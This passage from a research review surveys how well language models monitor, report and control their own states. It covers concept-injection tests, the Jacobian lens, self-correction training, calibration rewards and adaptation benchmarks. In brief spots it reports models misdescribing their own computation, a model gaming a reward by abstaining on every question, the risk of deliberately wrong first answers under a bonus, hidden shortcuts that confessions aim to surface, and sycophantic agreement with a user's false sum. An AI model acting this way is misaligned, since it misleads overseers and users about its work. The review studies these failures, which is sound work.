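Llama-3.1-8B predicted the labels better with more examples. It did best on the moral direction, worse on the leading principal components and worst on the later ones. It still performed well below a linear classifier with full access to the activations, so its predictions captured only part of the information in them. The model's control of its activations followed a similar pattern and was much weaker when the researchers supplied the sentence.

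Ji-An and colleagues call the set of directions that a model can report or control its "metacognitive space". To estimate its size, they divided the effect on the intended direction by the average effect across directions. The ratio was above 1 for components up to the 32nd and below 1 from the 128th on, so they estimated that the controllable space has between 32 and 128 dimensions. This is about 1 to 3 percent of the 4,096 dimensions of an activation in this model. The estimate is rough because it comes from a handful of components, and because 600 sentences on one subject can vary along at most 599 directions. Control was also imprecise. A prompt aimed at one of the leading components usually moved that component less than prompts aimed at others did.

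It is harder to tell whether the model reads its activations at all. The labels come from activations, but the activations come from the sentence, which is in the prompt. A model that notices that most sentences labeled 1 describe decent behavior can classify the next one from its meaning. That would also explain why the model did best on the moral direction, whose meaning is plain, and worst on components that correspond to nothing a reader would notice. Ji-An and colleagues concede that the task shows no ability beyond ordinary learning from examples in a prompt. As with confidence reports, if a second model predicted the labels equally well, that would show that the task doesn't require access to the first model's activations.

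### Injected concepts

Researchers can avoid this problem by putting something into the activations that isn't in the text. Lindsey (2026) did this with Anthropic models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. To get a direction for "bread", for instance, he recorded a model's activations just before it replied to a request to talk about bread and subtracted the average activations for other words. He then told the model that he could inject thoughts into its network, added the direction to the activations at one layer, and asked whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about.

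Another model graded the replies. To count as a success, a reply had to be coherent, say there was an injected thought, identify the concept, and report the detection before mentioning the word. The last condition matters because a model that has just written "bread" for no apparent reason could infer from its own text that something odd is going on.

Claude Opus 4.1 successfully reported injected thoughts in about 20 percent of trials when Lindsey used the most effective injection strength and layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the network. It reported none in 100 trials without an injection, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3 percent. If half of all trials contained an injection, at least 87 percent of this model's reported detections would then be real. The absence of a report would be weak evidence that there was no injection, since about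 45 percent of the trials without a successful report would contain one.

Weaker injections often went undetected, and stronger ones made the model ramble about the concept. In one failure, the injected concept was "ocean", and the model denied detecting anything but then remarked that the ocean remained calm. Other models did worse, and models without later training raised many false alarms and showed no net ability to detect injections, so the ability seems to depend on that training.

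In another test, closer to ordinary self-monitoring, Lindsey examined whether a model can tell its own output from words that someone else has inserted. He asked the model which word came to mind when it read a sentence, and forced the answer to be an unrelated word such as "bread". When he then asked whether it had meant to say this, the model usually called the answer an accident. It accepted the answer as intended more often if he had injected "bread" into its activations at the earlier sentence. Injecting a different word didn't have this effect, and neither did injecting "bread" after the forced answer.

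The model's judgment of its output therefore depended partly on its earlier activations. Lindsey interprets these as a record of what the model had intended. They might instead have made the sentence seem related to bread, so that "bread" seemed a reasonable answer when the model considered the question afresh. The model could still copy the sentence correctly, so the injection hadn't replaced the words, but it may have changed how the model interpreted them.

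He also tested control by telling models to think about aquariums, or not to, while copying an unrelated sentence. The aquarium direction was stronger in the activations when the instruction was to think about aquariums, but in most models it stayed above its normal level even when the instruction was not to. In Opus 4.1 it faded by the last layer, so it didn't show in the output. As in the neurofeedback task, the instruction itself may bring the concept into the activations. But sentences that only mentioned the concept in a positive or negative way produced a much smaller difference, so this is less likely to be the full explanation.

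### Does an injection merely bias the answer?

Adding a "bread" direction makes the word "bread" more likely, so a model that completes "I am thinking about" with that word has not shown that it detected anything. Lindsey makes this point and so relies on asking the model whether there is an injected thought at all. The bread direction does not obviously make "yes" more likely, but it might do so indirectly, by making all denials less likely or by making the model give whatever answer lets it talk about bread. He ran several controls on Opus 4.1.

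| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Ask unrelated questions to which the model normally answers no | No rise in yes answers |
| Invite the model to discuss any concept it likes if it detects nothing | Detection in 18% of 50 trials, about as before |
| Inject a random direction, at a much greater strength | Detection in 9 of 100 trials |
| Ask only whether the model is experiencing anything unusual | Yes answers rise from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 replies point to the concept |

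The first result rules out a general push toward answering "yes". The second counts against the idea that the model reports a detection so that it can mention the word, because here it could mention the word whether or not it reported a detection.

The other two results suggest that detecting an injection and identifying it are different abilities. The model sometimes reported an injection even when the injected direction was random and had no meaning, and the words it offered for that direction followed no pattern. When the prompt didn't explain injections, the model answered yes twice as often with an injection as without, but its output hardly ever included anything that fitted the concept. Both results fit a mechanism that responds to any unusual activation, which would be a crude but real form of monitoring. The model could then name the concept just because the injection biases it toward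 that word, with no further access to its own state.

The injection could still push the model toward "yes" specifically on questions about its own condition, which the unrelated questions wouldn't reveal. To rule out this explanation, researchers would have to find the internal representation that links the anomaly to the answer. Lindsey's definition of introspective awareness requires such a representation, and he acknowledges that he has only indirect evidence for it.

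*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) adapts the design to help separate the two abilities. Its prompt states that half the trials will contain an injected word, and it grades detection, identification and forced identification separately. Forced identification matters because a model may be able to name a concept that it wouldn't report unless pressed. However, a simple bias toward the injected word would produce a high score on that test alone.

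None of these tests involves a natural error. An injected concept is foreign to the computation around it, but a wrong product such as 398 results from the network's ordinary computation and may look no different from a right one. A model could be good at detecting injections and still miss its own arithmetic errors.

### What a model can put into words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) first identifies the representations that a model can put into words, then tests what else the network does with them. The term "global workspace" comes from global workspace theory, a theory of the brain in which a small part of what the brain processes becomes available to many of its systems at once, including speech.

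Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a tiny change to the activations at layer $\ell$ would change the last layer's activations at the same token and at later ones. They average this effect over token positions and 1,000 texts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\quad t'\ge t$$

Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and applying the model's normal output step gives a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model say, now or later. The averaging removes effects that occur in only one context. At any moment a few of the word directions are strongly active, and Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for all the combinations that such small sets can form. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) reports that the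 J-space accounts for less than 10 percent of the variance in any layer. It can hold about 25 active words, but these overlap in meaning and seem to amount to about six separate ideas.

The network also reasons with these directions. This is more informative than their effect on reports, which is expected because the directions were chosen for their effect on words. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to work out 3² − 2 while writing an unrelated sentence, the J-space contained 9 and then 7, although neither number appeared in the text. With the J-space suppressed, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex internal reasoning.

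In the clearest experiment, a model read a passage in Spanish, and researchers replaced the "Spanish" direction with "French". When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French, and when asked for the country's currency before the euro, it answered the franc instead of the peseta. But when it continued the passage, it kept writing in Spanish. The injected bias account does not easily explain this, since a general push toward French should have changed the continuation too. Answering questions about the passage and continuing it evidently depended on different representations of the passage's language.

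A model's report can be wrong about the process that is producing its text. Ji-An and colleagues recount an example from earlier work at Anthropic, in which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Part of the network estimated that the sum was near 92, which contributed to the right answer. When researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described steps that didn't match what the network had done. Dehaene and colleagues compare such cases to people inventing explanations for choices whose real causes they can't observe.

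Some of the lens readouts look like self-monitoring. While Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the words "halfway" and "done" appeared in the J-space but not in the output, which suggests that the network kept track of its progress. "BUT" appeared when the researchers forced the model to begin a reply that went against its preferences, and "damn" appeared when it failed to suppress a thought it had been told not to have. Gurnee and colleagues found that later training had given the J-space the viewpoint of the assistant that the model plays, which fits the finding that models without that training did poorly in the injection test. Dehaene and colleagues call such observations preliminary signs of self-monitoring. They are still only readouts, and if "BUT" appeared without changing the reply, that would show monitoring but not control.

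The lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the layers. Neel Nanda, who leads a group at Google DeepMind that studies the inner workings of language models, has independently replicated some of the findings on an open model.

The work suggests why a model might report 95 percent confidence after a wrong step. An error signal may exist in the activations, where a probe can find it, but outside the J-space, so the model can't put it into words. Researchers could test this by measuring how much of a correctness probe's direction lies in the J-space, and whether moving the signal into the J-space changes the percentage the model writes.

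## Training experiments: can the functions be taught?

If a network contains a signal of its own errors but its reports don't reflect that signal, training might make them do so. In a training experiment, researchers change what they reward and measure which of the four functions change.

The best-known case was unplanned. In early 2025, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek reported that a model wrote longer chains of thought and re-examined its earlier steps more often as it was trained by reinforcement learning. The reward depended mainly on the final answer and gave no credit for reflection. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) describes the result as search emerging within a single text, where a model tries an approach, checks it and may abandon it.

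Their measurements show that Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, already checked results and abandoned failing approaches before reinforcement learning began. Gandhi and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning can only amplify behaviors that already appear in successful attempts. Some of the reported growth in reflection may therefore be an increase in something the original model already did.

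### What a final-answer reward encourages

This kind of training samples several answers to a problem, scores them, and makes the text of the better ones more likely. If a successful answer contains "wait, let me check", that phrase becomes more likely too, whether or not the model had detected an error.

Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 problems right, and rechecking every answer would correct 10 wrong ones and spoil 2 right ones. A model that always rechecks scores 68, and one that rechecks only its wrong answers scores 70. Learning to recheck therefore adds 8 points, but learning when to recheck adds only 2 more. A penalty for long answers would make selective checking more valuable. Stated confidence doesn't affect the score, so the model could claim to be certain of all 100 answers without losing points.

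### Priming a model to check its work

Gandhi and colleagues used the same reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores, but after 250 training steps Qwen solved about 60 percent of the puzzles and Llama about 30 percent.

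The researchers suspected that four behaviors explained the difference: verification, backtracking, setting subgoals, and backward chaining (working back from the target). Before training, Qwen showed all four much more often than Llama. To test this, they fine-tuned Llama on example solutions, a step they call priming, and then repeated the reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the examples that displayed the behaviors.

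| Examples used to prime Llama | Result after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| None | About 30% |
| Empty chains of thought | About 30–35% |
| Placeholder text as long as the real examples | About 30–35% |
| All four behaviors | As good as Qwen or better |
| All four behaviors, but only wrong solutions | Same as with the correct solutions |

The placeholder control shows that longer answers alone didn't help. Priming with backtracking also improved Qwen, while priming with empty chains made it stop exploring the behaviors. But all the behavioral example sets included backtracking, so the experiment doesn't show what verification would achieve by itself.

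In another experiment, the researchers replaced the Countdown examples with rewritten mathematics pages from the web, but kept Countdown for the reinforcement learning and the final test. Llama matched Qwen after training on pages rich in the four behaviors and improved little after training on pages with few of them.

Wrong solutions worked as well as correct ones for priming, so priming seems to have taught searching rather than better judgment. Countdown also requires little judgment, because the puzzle states the target and a model that has written "8 × 35 = 280" only has to compare 280 with it. Later in training, Qwen wrote fewer such comparisons and tried one solution after another until one worked. That form of control would not have shown up in a count of reflective phrases. In Kang and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment, reflective examples mostly improved the models' first answers,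 which suggests that such examples can also help in other ways.

### Training a second attempt

Most mathematics problems don't state a target to check the answer against. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) addresses this harder case. The model answers a problem, is told there might be an error, and answers again. As in Huang and colleagues' experiments, it isn't told whether its first answer was right.

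They first fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on recorded corrections. One method, STaR, kept only attempts in which the model had fixed a wrong answer. The other, Pair-SFT, matched a wrong answer with a correct answer to the same problem. The table shows percentages of all problems in MATH, a set of competition problems.

| Training | First answer right | Second answer right | Corrected | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
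| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| STaR | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| STaR, plus examples with two right answers | 53.6 | 54.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Pair-SFT, plus examples with two right answers | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 |

In the basic version of STaR, every first answer in the training data was wrong, so the model had no examples of when to leave an answer alone. With such examples added, the model spoiled fewer correct answers but also fixed fewer wrong ones, and the last model in the table did neither. Kumar and colleagues call this "behavior collapse", in which the model learns to give its best answer first and then barely change it. They also found a distribution shift. As training continued, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of old errors and worse at correcting the new ones it was making.

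Their method, SCoRe, avoids the distribution shift by using reinforcement learning on the model's current attempts. To prevent collapse, it has two stages. The first rewards only the second answer and penalizes changes to the model's way of producing first answers, so the model has to learn to revise. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus for improvement. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026), which reimplements SCoRe as a baseline, gives the bonus as

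$$\alpha(r_2-r_1),\quad \alpha=10$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. By the time the second attempt begins, $r_1$ is fixed. A right second answer is therefore worth 11 points more than a wrong one, instead of 1, whether the model is fixing an error or keeping a right answer. The bonus should count only toward the second attempt, because otherwise the model could profit from getting the first one wrong on purpose.

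Kumar and colleagues report that SCoRe improved self-correction by 15.6 percentage points on MATH and 9.1 on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. Both figures are relative to the original model's change in accuracy between its first and second attempts. On MATH, the original model's second answers were 11.2 points less accurate than its first, while SCoRe's were about 4.4 points more accurate, so most of the gain came from eliminating that loss. However, for the same number of samples, using some for revisions worked better than using all of them for independent first answers, which suggests that the revisions made some use of the earlier attempt.

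The separate second prompt has since become less important because reasoning models revise within one chain of thought. In Tsui's tests, they corrected most planted errors without being prompted to.

### Rewarding a model for knowing what it knows

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park and colleagues directly trained a model to report how sure it is, which SCoRe does not do. They gave the model a trivia question and, in a separate prompt, asked whether it knew the answer. The model couldn't see its own answer when it replied yes or no, so the task tests monitoring of stored knowledge, not of text in progress.

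A right answer earned one point, and so did a yes or no that matched whether the answer was right. Their training method, an evolution strategy, makes $N$ copies of the model, adds random noise $\epsilon_i$ to the weights of each, and scores every copy on both tasks. It then moves the weights toward the better copies:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \frac{\alpha}{N}\,\big(s_1\epsilon_1 + s_2\epsilon_2 + \dots + s_N\epsilon_N\big)$$

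Here $w$ stands for the weights, $\alpha$ for the step size and $s_i$ for a copy's score relative to the others. The measure of self-knowledge is

$$d'_{\text{type2}} = z(\text{yes when right}) - z(\text{yes when wrong})$$

with $z$ as in signal detection theory. A value of 0 means that the yes and no replies give no information about correctness. The table shows how the training signal affected Qwen2.5-1.5B on TriviaQA.

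| Training signal | Accuracy (%) | $d'_{\text{type2}}$ |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 42.9 | 0.20 |
| Right answers only | 44.2 | 0.24 |
| Matching yes or no only | 35.7 | 0.65 |
| Both | 41.9 | 0.93 |
| Calibrated confidence (a different method) | 41.8 | 0.43 |

After training with both rewards, the model still claimed to know the answer in about 58 percent of the cases it got right, but the share of wrong cases in which it made this claim fell from about 50 to 23 percent. Its score was similar to those of GPT-5.2 (0.94) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.95), which had no such training but answered far more questions correctly.

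Because the first run rewarded only the match, the model answered "I don't know" to every question, which made its self-assessment easy to get right. The figures in the table come from a second run with a smaller step size. Training a model to abstain can also fail to improve its self-knowledge. In the version of the model without instruction training, R-Tuning raised a measure of abstention from 14.7 to 92.8 percent but lowered $d'_{\text{type2}}$ from 0.44 to −0.24.

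To test whether the model was relying on familiar topics, the researchers taught it invented facts from FictionalQA, then trained its self-knowledge on ordinary trivia only. Its $d'_{\text{type2}}$ on the invented facts rose from 0.20 to 0.65. But the model had learned only half of the question-and-answer pairs. If the test included both halves, as the model's 51 percent accuracy suggests, it could have done well by recognizing questions it had seen. Such recognition would still be information about itself, because an outside reader couldn't tell from the wording which questions the model had studied.

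### Rewarding faithful expressions of uncertainty

In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) trained models to state confidence that matches their own uncertainty, a property called faithful calibration. The model attaches a confidence score to each sentence of its answer, and software compares these scores with the agreement among samples. The reward combines faithful calibration with accuracy, ordinary calibration and correct formatting.

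Their method, RLMF, adds a second judgment, in which the model estimates what fraction of its confidence scores are faithful. If $F_{\text{pred}}$ is the estimate and $F_{\text{gold}}$ the measured fraction, its accuracy is

$$Z = 1-(F_{\text{pred}}-F_{\text{gold}})^2$$

For answers with above-average faithfulness, the training multiplies the faithfulness part of the learning signal by $1+Z$. An answer with good scores therefore counts for more when the model judges those scores accurately.

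Liu and colleagues trained on 2,000 factual questions from PopQA and tested on ten datasets. Their faithfulness measure ranges from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Model and test | Before | Ordinary reinforcement learning | RLMF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, average of ten datasets | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-8B, average of ten datasets | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-8B, PopQA | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
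| Qwen3-8B, HaluEval | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.82 |

With ordinary reinforcement learning, Qwen improved on the kind of question it was trained on but got much worse on HaluEval, a hallucination test. RLMF improved results on both. With RLMF, these small models also outscored GPT-5, which got 0.61 with a prompt designed to improve its faithfulness.

It is less clear that the self-judgment caused the gain. If 80 percent of an answer's scores are faithful, the multiplier is 1.99 when the model estimates 70 percent and still 1.75 when it estimates 30 percent. RLMF gives nearly double weight to most of the better answers, however well the model judged them. A comparison with a constant multiplier of about 1.9 would separate the effect of the self-judgment from the effect of the added weight.

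RLMF worked about equally well at low and high levels of uncertainty. This suggests that the gains in faithfulness didn't come only from models changing their uncertainty instead of learning to report it, for example by giving the same answer every time and claiming certainty. But faithfulness alone doesn't make a model useful. When Liu and colleagues chose the PopQA training questions at random, Qwen's faithfulness was 0.76 but its accuracy fell from 55 to 23 percent.

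### Rewarding an honest report

In December 2025, OpenAI introduced "confessions", which separate the reward for self-assessment from the reward for the answer. The model answers, then writes a report on what it did, and training rewards the report only for honesty. Admitting a shortcut therefore doesn't reduce the reward for the answer. If the report's reward also has no effect on the answer, training gives the model no incentive to answer badly to make the report easier, as the trivia model did.

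Confessions train self-evaluation more directly than self-control, because the model finishes its answer before it starts the report. A harness could use the report to request another attempt. But rewarding honesty can't ensure that the model detects every mistake, and an honest report will omit the ones it missed.

### Does better accuracy mean better monitoring?

A higher task score is poor evidence of better monitoring. When Park and colleagues rewarded only right answers, self-knowledge hardly changed, but accuracy rose only 1.3 points, so this was a weak test. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, ordinary reinforcement learning raised Qwen's accuracy from 55 to 59 percent, while its average faithfulness fell slightly.

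Monitoring can also improve while accuracy stays the same. Park and colleagues used GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same trivia questions. Its $d'_{\text{type2}}$ rose from 0.29 to 0.87, while its accuracy stayed at about 35 percent. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* by Liu and colleagues describes a study in which reasoning models were no better than other models at predicting their own success. Higher accuracy doesn't establish better evaluation. However, the survey also cites work in which training a model to verify its answers improved its reasoning, so better evaluation may sometimes raise accuracy.

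### A general function or a habit?

Park and colleagues' results suggest that self-knowledge transfers, but less to tasks that differ more from the training. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, $d'_{\text{type2}}$ rose by 0.73 on TriviaQA and by 0.27 to 0.82 on three other sets of factual questions. It rose by only 0.14 to 0.21 on questions in Chinese, Korean and Spanish, but these results are hard to interpret because the model answered fewer than 10 percent of those questions correctly. On school science problems that require some reasoning, it rose by 0.14, compared with 0.34 for a 7-billion-parameter version.

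A more demanding test is whether the model acts on what it has learned to report. Park and colleagues combined both tasks in one prompt, in a format never used in training, that told the model to say "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. They measured how often the model's choice to answer or abstain agreed with whether it was correct. For the smallest model, agreement rose from 52 to 65 percent after training with the evolution strategy but only to 55 percent after GRPO, although GRPO had raised its $d'_{\text{type2}}$ to 0.70. A general increase in abstention could account for some of these gains. Even so, most of what GRPO taught this model seems to have been tied to the yes-or-no question. GRPO training carried over somewhat better in the 3-billion-parameter model, raising agreement from 60 to 65 percent, while the evolution strategy raised it to 78 percent.

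## Tests under changing conditions and repeated attempts

Training can make a model better at judging itself by changing its weights. A system that adapts during use must instead rely on what it carries forward from earlier work. Ji and colleagues describe adaptation as adjusting capacities, limits, memories and strategies over time. Adaptation has the least evidence of the four functions, and the right test for it depends on how long the system should retain what it learns.

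| Time scale | What can carry the lesson | How to test whether it does |
|---|---|---|
| Within one response | The text so far and the activations computed over it | Replace the reasoning and keep the rest of the text |
| Within a session | The accumulated transcript, including results | Hide the results or swap them for another system's |
| Across sessions | Saved notes, rules or changed weights | Run later sessions without them |

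*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) applies the first of these tests to an agent, a language model that acts through tools. The agent saw pairs of file-management histories. In one history of each pair, a file was locked, so moving it broke a rule. In the other, the file was unlocked. Without written reasoning, the agent moved the locked file in 17 pairs and the unlocked file in 4. With its own reasoning, it moved the locked file in 4 pairs and the unlocked file in 37. When the researchers swapped the reasoning between the two histories, it moved the locked file in 39 pairs and the unlocked file in 4. The agent followed the reasoning even when the history contradicted it, so the update affected its actions through the text. However, the update concerned a file, not the quality of the agent's own work.

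### Learning about the task or about oneself

Text in a model's prompt can change its behavior while its weights stay fixed. Researchers call this in-context learning, and it is easy to mistake for adaptation through self-regulation. Suppose the model in the pencil problem writes 398, corrects the error and gets its later products right. The correction in the transcript may have served as a worked example, and one from a textbook might have helped as much. The improvement counts as self-regulation only if the model's assessment of its own work contributed to it, for instance if the model concluded that it tends to make mistakes on two-digit products and should split them.

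An experiment can isolate the contribution of the model's reflection by keeping the attempts and their results but leaving out the reflection. Another condition can replace it with a reflection of the same length about an unrelated mistake. If the model improves equally in all conditions, the reflection added nothing. The later problems should also be new, because on a repeated problem the model can just avoid its previous answer. If problems are repeated, the experiment also needs a condition in which the model retries without feedback, because a model with a 30 percent chance of success on each independent attempt will succeed at least once in three attempts 66 percent of the time.

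*Illusions of reflection* (2025) measures how often a model's revision fails in the same way as the answer it has just criticized, and compares that rate with the rate expected by chance as a control. The control matters because a model that makes mostly one kind of error will often repeat it, whether or not the criticism affected the revision.

A fast change of behavior doesn't show that a model has assessed its own reasoning either. In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026), people and models learned a set of correct responses that later reversed without warning. After a single error, both switched all their responses, including those to items they hadn't yet seen since the reversal. Gradual learning of each response can't explain this, so the models must have inferred that the hidden rule had changed. But they could infer this without assessing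 their own reasoning, because the error revealed which rule was now in force.

### Card sorting

The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which psychologists have used since the 1940s, has a similar design. The player matches cards by color, shape or number and learns only whether each match was right. After a run of correct matches, the matching rule changes without notice.

In *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025), every model was much less accurate than people, even though the instructions warned that the rule would change. The models also did no better the longer a rule stayed the same. Not all newer models fall short of people. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, tested ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Several scored within the range of the 11 human participants, and on text versions of the tests the best models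 matched or exceeded that range.

Their score for each rule is $5/g$, where $g$ is the number of guesses the player needs to get five right in a row. If cards match in only one way and the player can't foresee a change, the first guess after it is wrong and two rules remain. The player then needs six or seven guesses in total, for an average score of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{5}{6}+\tfrac{5}{7}\right)\approx 0.77$$

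People averaged 0.815 on the easiest version. Some may have learned to expect a change after every fifth correct match, or benefited from cards that matched in more than one way. A high score can therefore come from anticipating the changes as well as from responding quickly to errors.

When weaker models sorted images of cards, they made most of their errors after finding the right rule. They drifted away from it or returned to a rule that the feedback had already excluded, so they seem to have had trouble holding on to a conclusion they had reached. Haznitrama and colleagues also had software restate the current guess and the feedback on every turn, so that the models didn't have to keep track of them alone. These notes tended to help with card sorting, although even on the harder image version the gain fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.052).

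In *AdaExploreBench* (2026), agents explore an environment in which new factors can replace the ones that matter, or a factor's effect can reverse. In 17.7 percent of episodes, agents identified both replacements but missed the reversal, while the opposite happened in 4.1 percent. The paper attributes this difference to old assumptions that agents fail to question. But reversals might be harder to detect even for an agent that does question its assumptions, because it has to work out the direction of the effect both before and after the change.

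Card sorting also helps the agent by offering only a few possible rules. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) removes that help. Its agents learn which objects activate a device, and after several successes the kind of rule changes without warning, for example from needing two objects together to needing any one of a set. The agent doesn't know such a change is possible and has to learn the new rule from scratch.

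### Tools that silently stop working

Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, adapted the card test into a problem a working agent could face. The agent handled scheduling requests with three groups of tools, A, B and C, which did the same job under different names. Only one group worked at a time, and tools from the other two returned a bare failure message. Group A worked for the first 15 turns and group B for the next 25. Ye then continued each session in three ways: B kept working, A worked again, or C worked for the first time.

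For the turns after that split, the table shows first the percentage of calls that went to the working group, then the percentage of turns in which the agent completed the task. An agent could complete a task even if some of the tools it called failed.

| Model | B keeps working | A works again | C works for the first time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 52 / 98 | 52 / 100 | 25 / 87 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 86 / 94 | 53 / 75 | 40 / 66 |
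| MiMo V2.5 | 40 / 100 | 82 / 99 | 17 / 60 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 70 / 80 | 74 / 74 | 23 / 39 |

The results after a change need to be compared with the column in which nothing changed. GPT-5.5 sent only half of its calls to the working group after A returned, but it did the same when nothing had changed, so the low share does not necessarily indicate poor adaptation. It usually called more than one group, so some of its calls could reach A when A came back. MiMo's 82 percent probably reflects that it had never given up A, since it sent only 40 percent of its calls to B when B kept working. DeepSeek V4 Pro tended to settle on one group early in a session and stay with it, which worked well or badly depending on the group.

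Ye's overall score multiplies the shares of correct calls after each change. An agent that always calls two groups, one of which works, scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 after two changes, even if it completes every task. The score therefore depends more on how exclusively an agent uses the working group than on whether it adapts.

Adding an instruction to reuse the last tool that had worked and to switch groups after a failure raised GPT-5.5's average score from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek's from 0.38 to 0.74. MiMo and Gemini hardly improved. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek could evidently use the failure messages once the prompt told them how to respond. But a short program could follow the same instructions and make at most two wrong calls after each change, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model had evaluated its own work.

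### When steady performance counts

GPT-5.5's steady results when A returned may not show that it adapted, because the change may not have made the task harder. The philosopher Fleig-Goldstein (2026) addresses this problem in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, where he defines meta-reflection as the capacity to keep performing as well as one's limits allow by changing strategy when those limits change. A limit can be a lack of time or memory, or a misleading sentence in the prompt. If a student who usually needs an hour for a test does equally well in 45 minutes, the student has adapted. Doing equally well on paper of a different color doesn't show adaptation, because the color doesn't make the test harder.

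Steady performance therefore counts as adaptation only if the system had to change its behavior. Fleig-Goldstein accepts several kinds of evidence for this, such as a visible switch of tactics, longer computation, or a drop in performance among similar systems under the same pressure. By that standard, GPT-5.5 didn't demonstrate adaptation when A returned, since it used much the same mix of tools as before. The evidence for adaptation is stronger when C took over. GPT-5.5 then called all three groups in 51 percent of turns, compared with 16 percent when B kept working, and so found the new group most of the time.

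Fleig-Goldstein's own example of success is weaker. GPT-3 would answer that 3 + 3 is 6 and then agree with a user who insisted on 7, whereas GPT-4 kept to 6. He takes this as GPT-4 shifting away from its usual deference to users. But the comparison is between two models, and GPT-4 may have been more certain of the sum. His example of failure is more convincing. Asked for a room with no elephant, an image model draws one. When the user objects, it acknowledges the feedback with an apology but draws another elephant, showing no change of strategy.

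### Does experience improve self-assessment?

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested whether models learn about their own abilities, as the agent in the tool test learned about its tools. The researchers offered each model nine contracts in a row, each to write a short program. A success paid $1, a failure cost $1, and declining paid nothing. Before each contract, the model estimated its chance of success and decided whether to accept. Earlier contracts stayed in its context, along with the results of those it had accepted. The researchers ran 512 such sequences per model and chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them.

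All the models stayed overconfident, with average estimates above 50 percent even after repeated failures, but some became more selective. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted only about half of the offers and earned more, while GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before and roughly broke even. Sonnet 3.5 did not, however, get better at telling which tasks it could solve.

It could still earn more because of how the payoffs work. If it accepts a fraction $T$ of the contracts it can fulfill and a fraction $F$ of those it can't, its expected profit per contract is

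$$\tfrac{1}{2}(T-F)$$

A model earns nothing if it accepts every contract, which makes both fractions 1, or if it accepts half at random. If its confidence has an AUROC of 0.7, then under the usual bell-curve assumption it earns about 3 cents per contract by accepting the 95 percent it is most confident about and 14 cents by accepting the top half. Sonnet 3.5 therefore seems to have adapted its control by changing its cutoff for accepting contracts, while its monitoring stayed about the same.

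Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models' decisions were approximately rational given their estimates, and attribute the large drop in acceptance to risk aversion. Alternatively, the stated percentages may not have fully reflected what the models had learned from their failures. The transcript also contained enough information to show that these contracts often failed. If another model's record of failures made Sonnet 3.5 equally cautious, then Sonnet 3.5 would have learned about the contracts and not specifically about itself. The models had to decide without a chain of thought, which may have limited what they could learn.

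These results are more encouraging than those of the feedback experiment in MIRROR, where habitual bets could have hidden any learning.

Experience within a single long task helped less. Barkan and colleagues had ten models work on 499 software problems and state their confidence after every tool call. Only GPT-4o became much less overconfident, while the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. Their ability to tell tasks they would solve from those they would fail improved at first and then fell below its starting level, because their confidence also gradually rose on the tasks they eventually failed. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

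Barkan and colleagues report a similar pattern in earlier work by Cash and colleagues (2025), who compared people and models on trivia and on interpreting drawings. Many models were more overconfident after doing a task than before it. An attempt should provide evidence about how hard the task was, but these models either lacked that evidence or didn't use it. In their survey, Liu and colleagues list the study among those that find models are far from judging their confidence effectively, although the models Cash and colleagues tested separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as people did.

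Newer models are still overconfident before they start a task. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to predict whether they would solve tasks in a computer terminal. On the easier of two task sets, GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points and Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, by 38. Both lowered their predictions on the harder set, but by less than their success rates fell. They made each prediction from the task description alone, so the test doesn't show whether a record of their failures would have corrected their overconfidence.

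### Lessons saved for the next attempt

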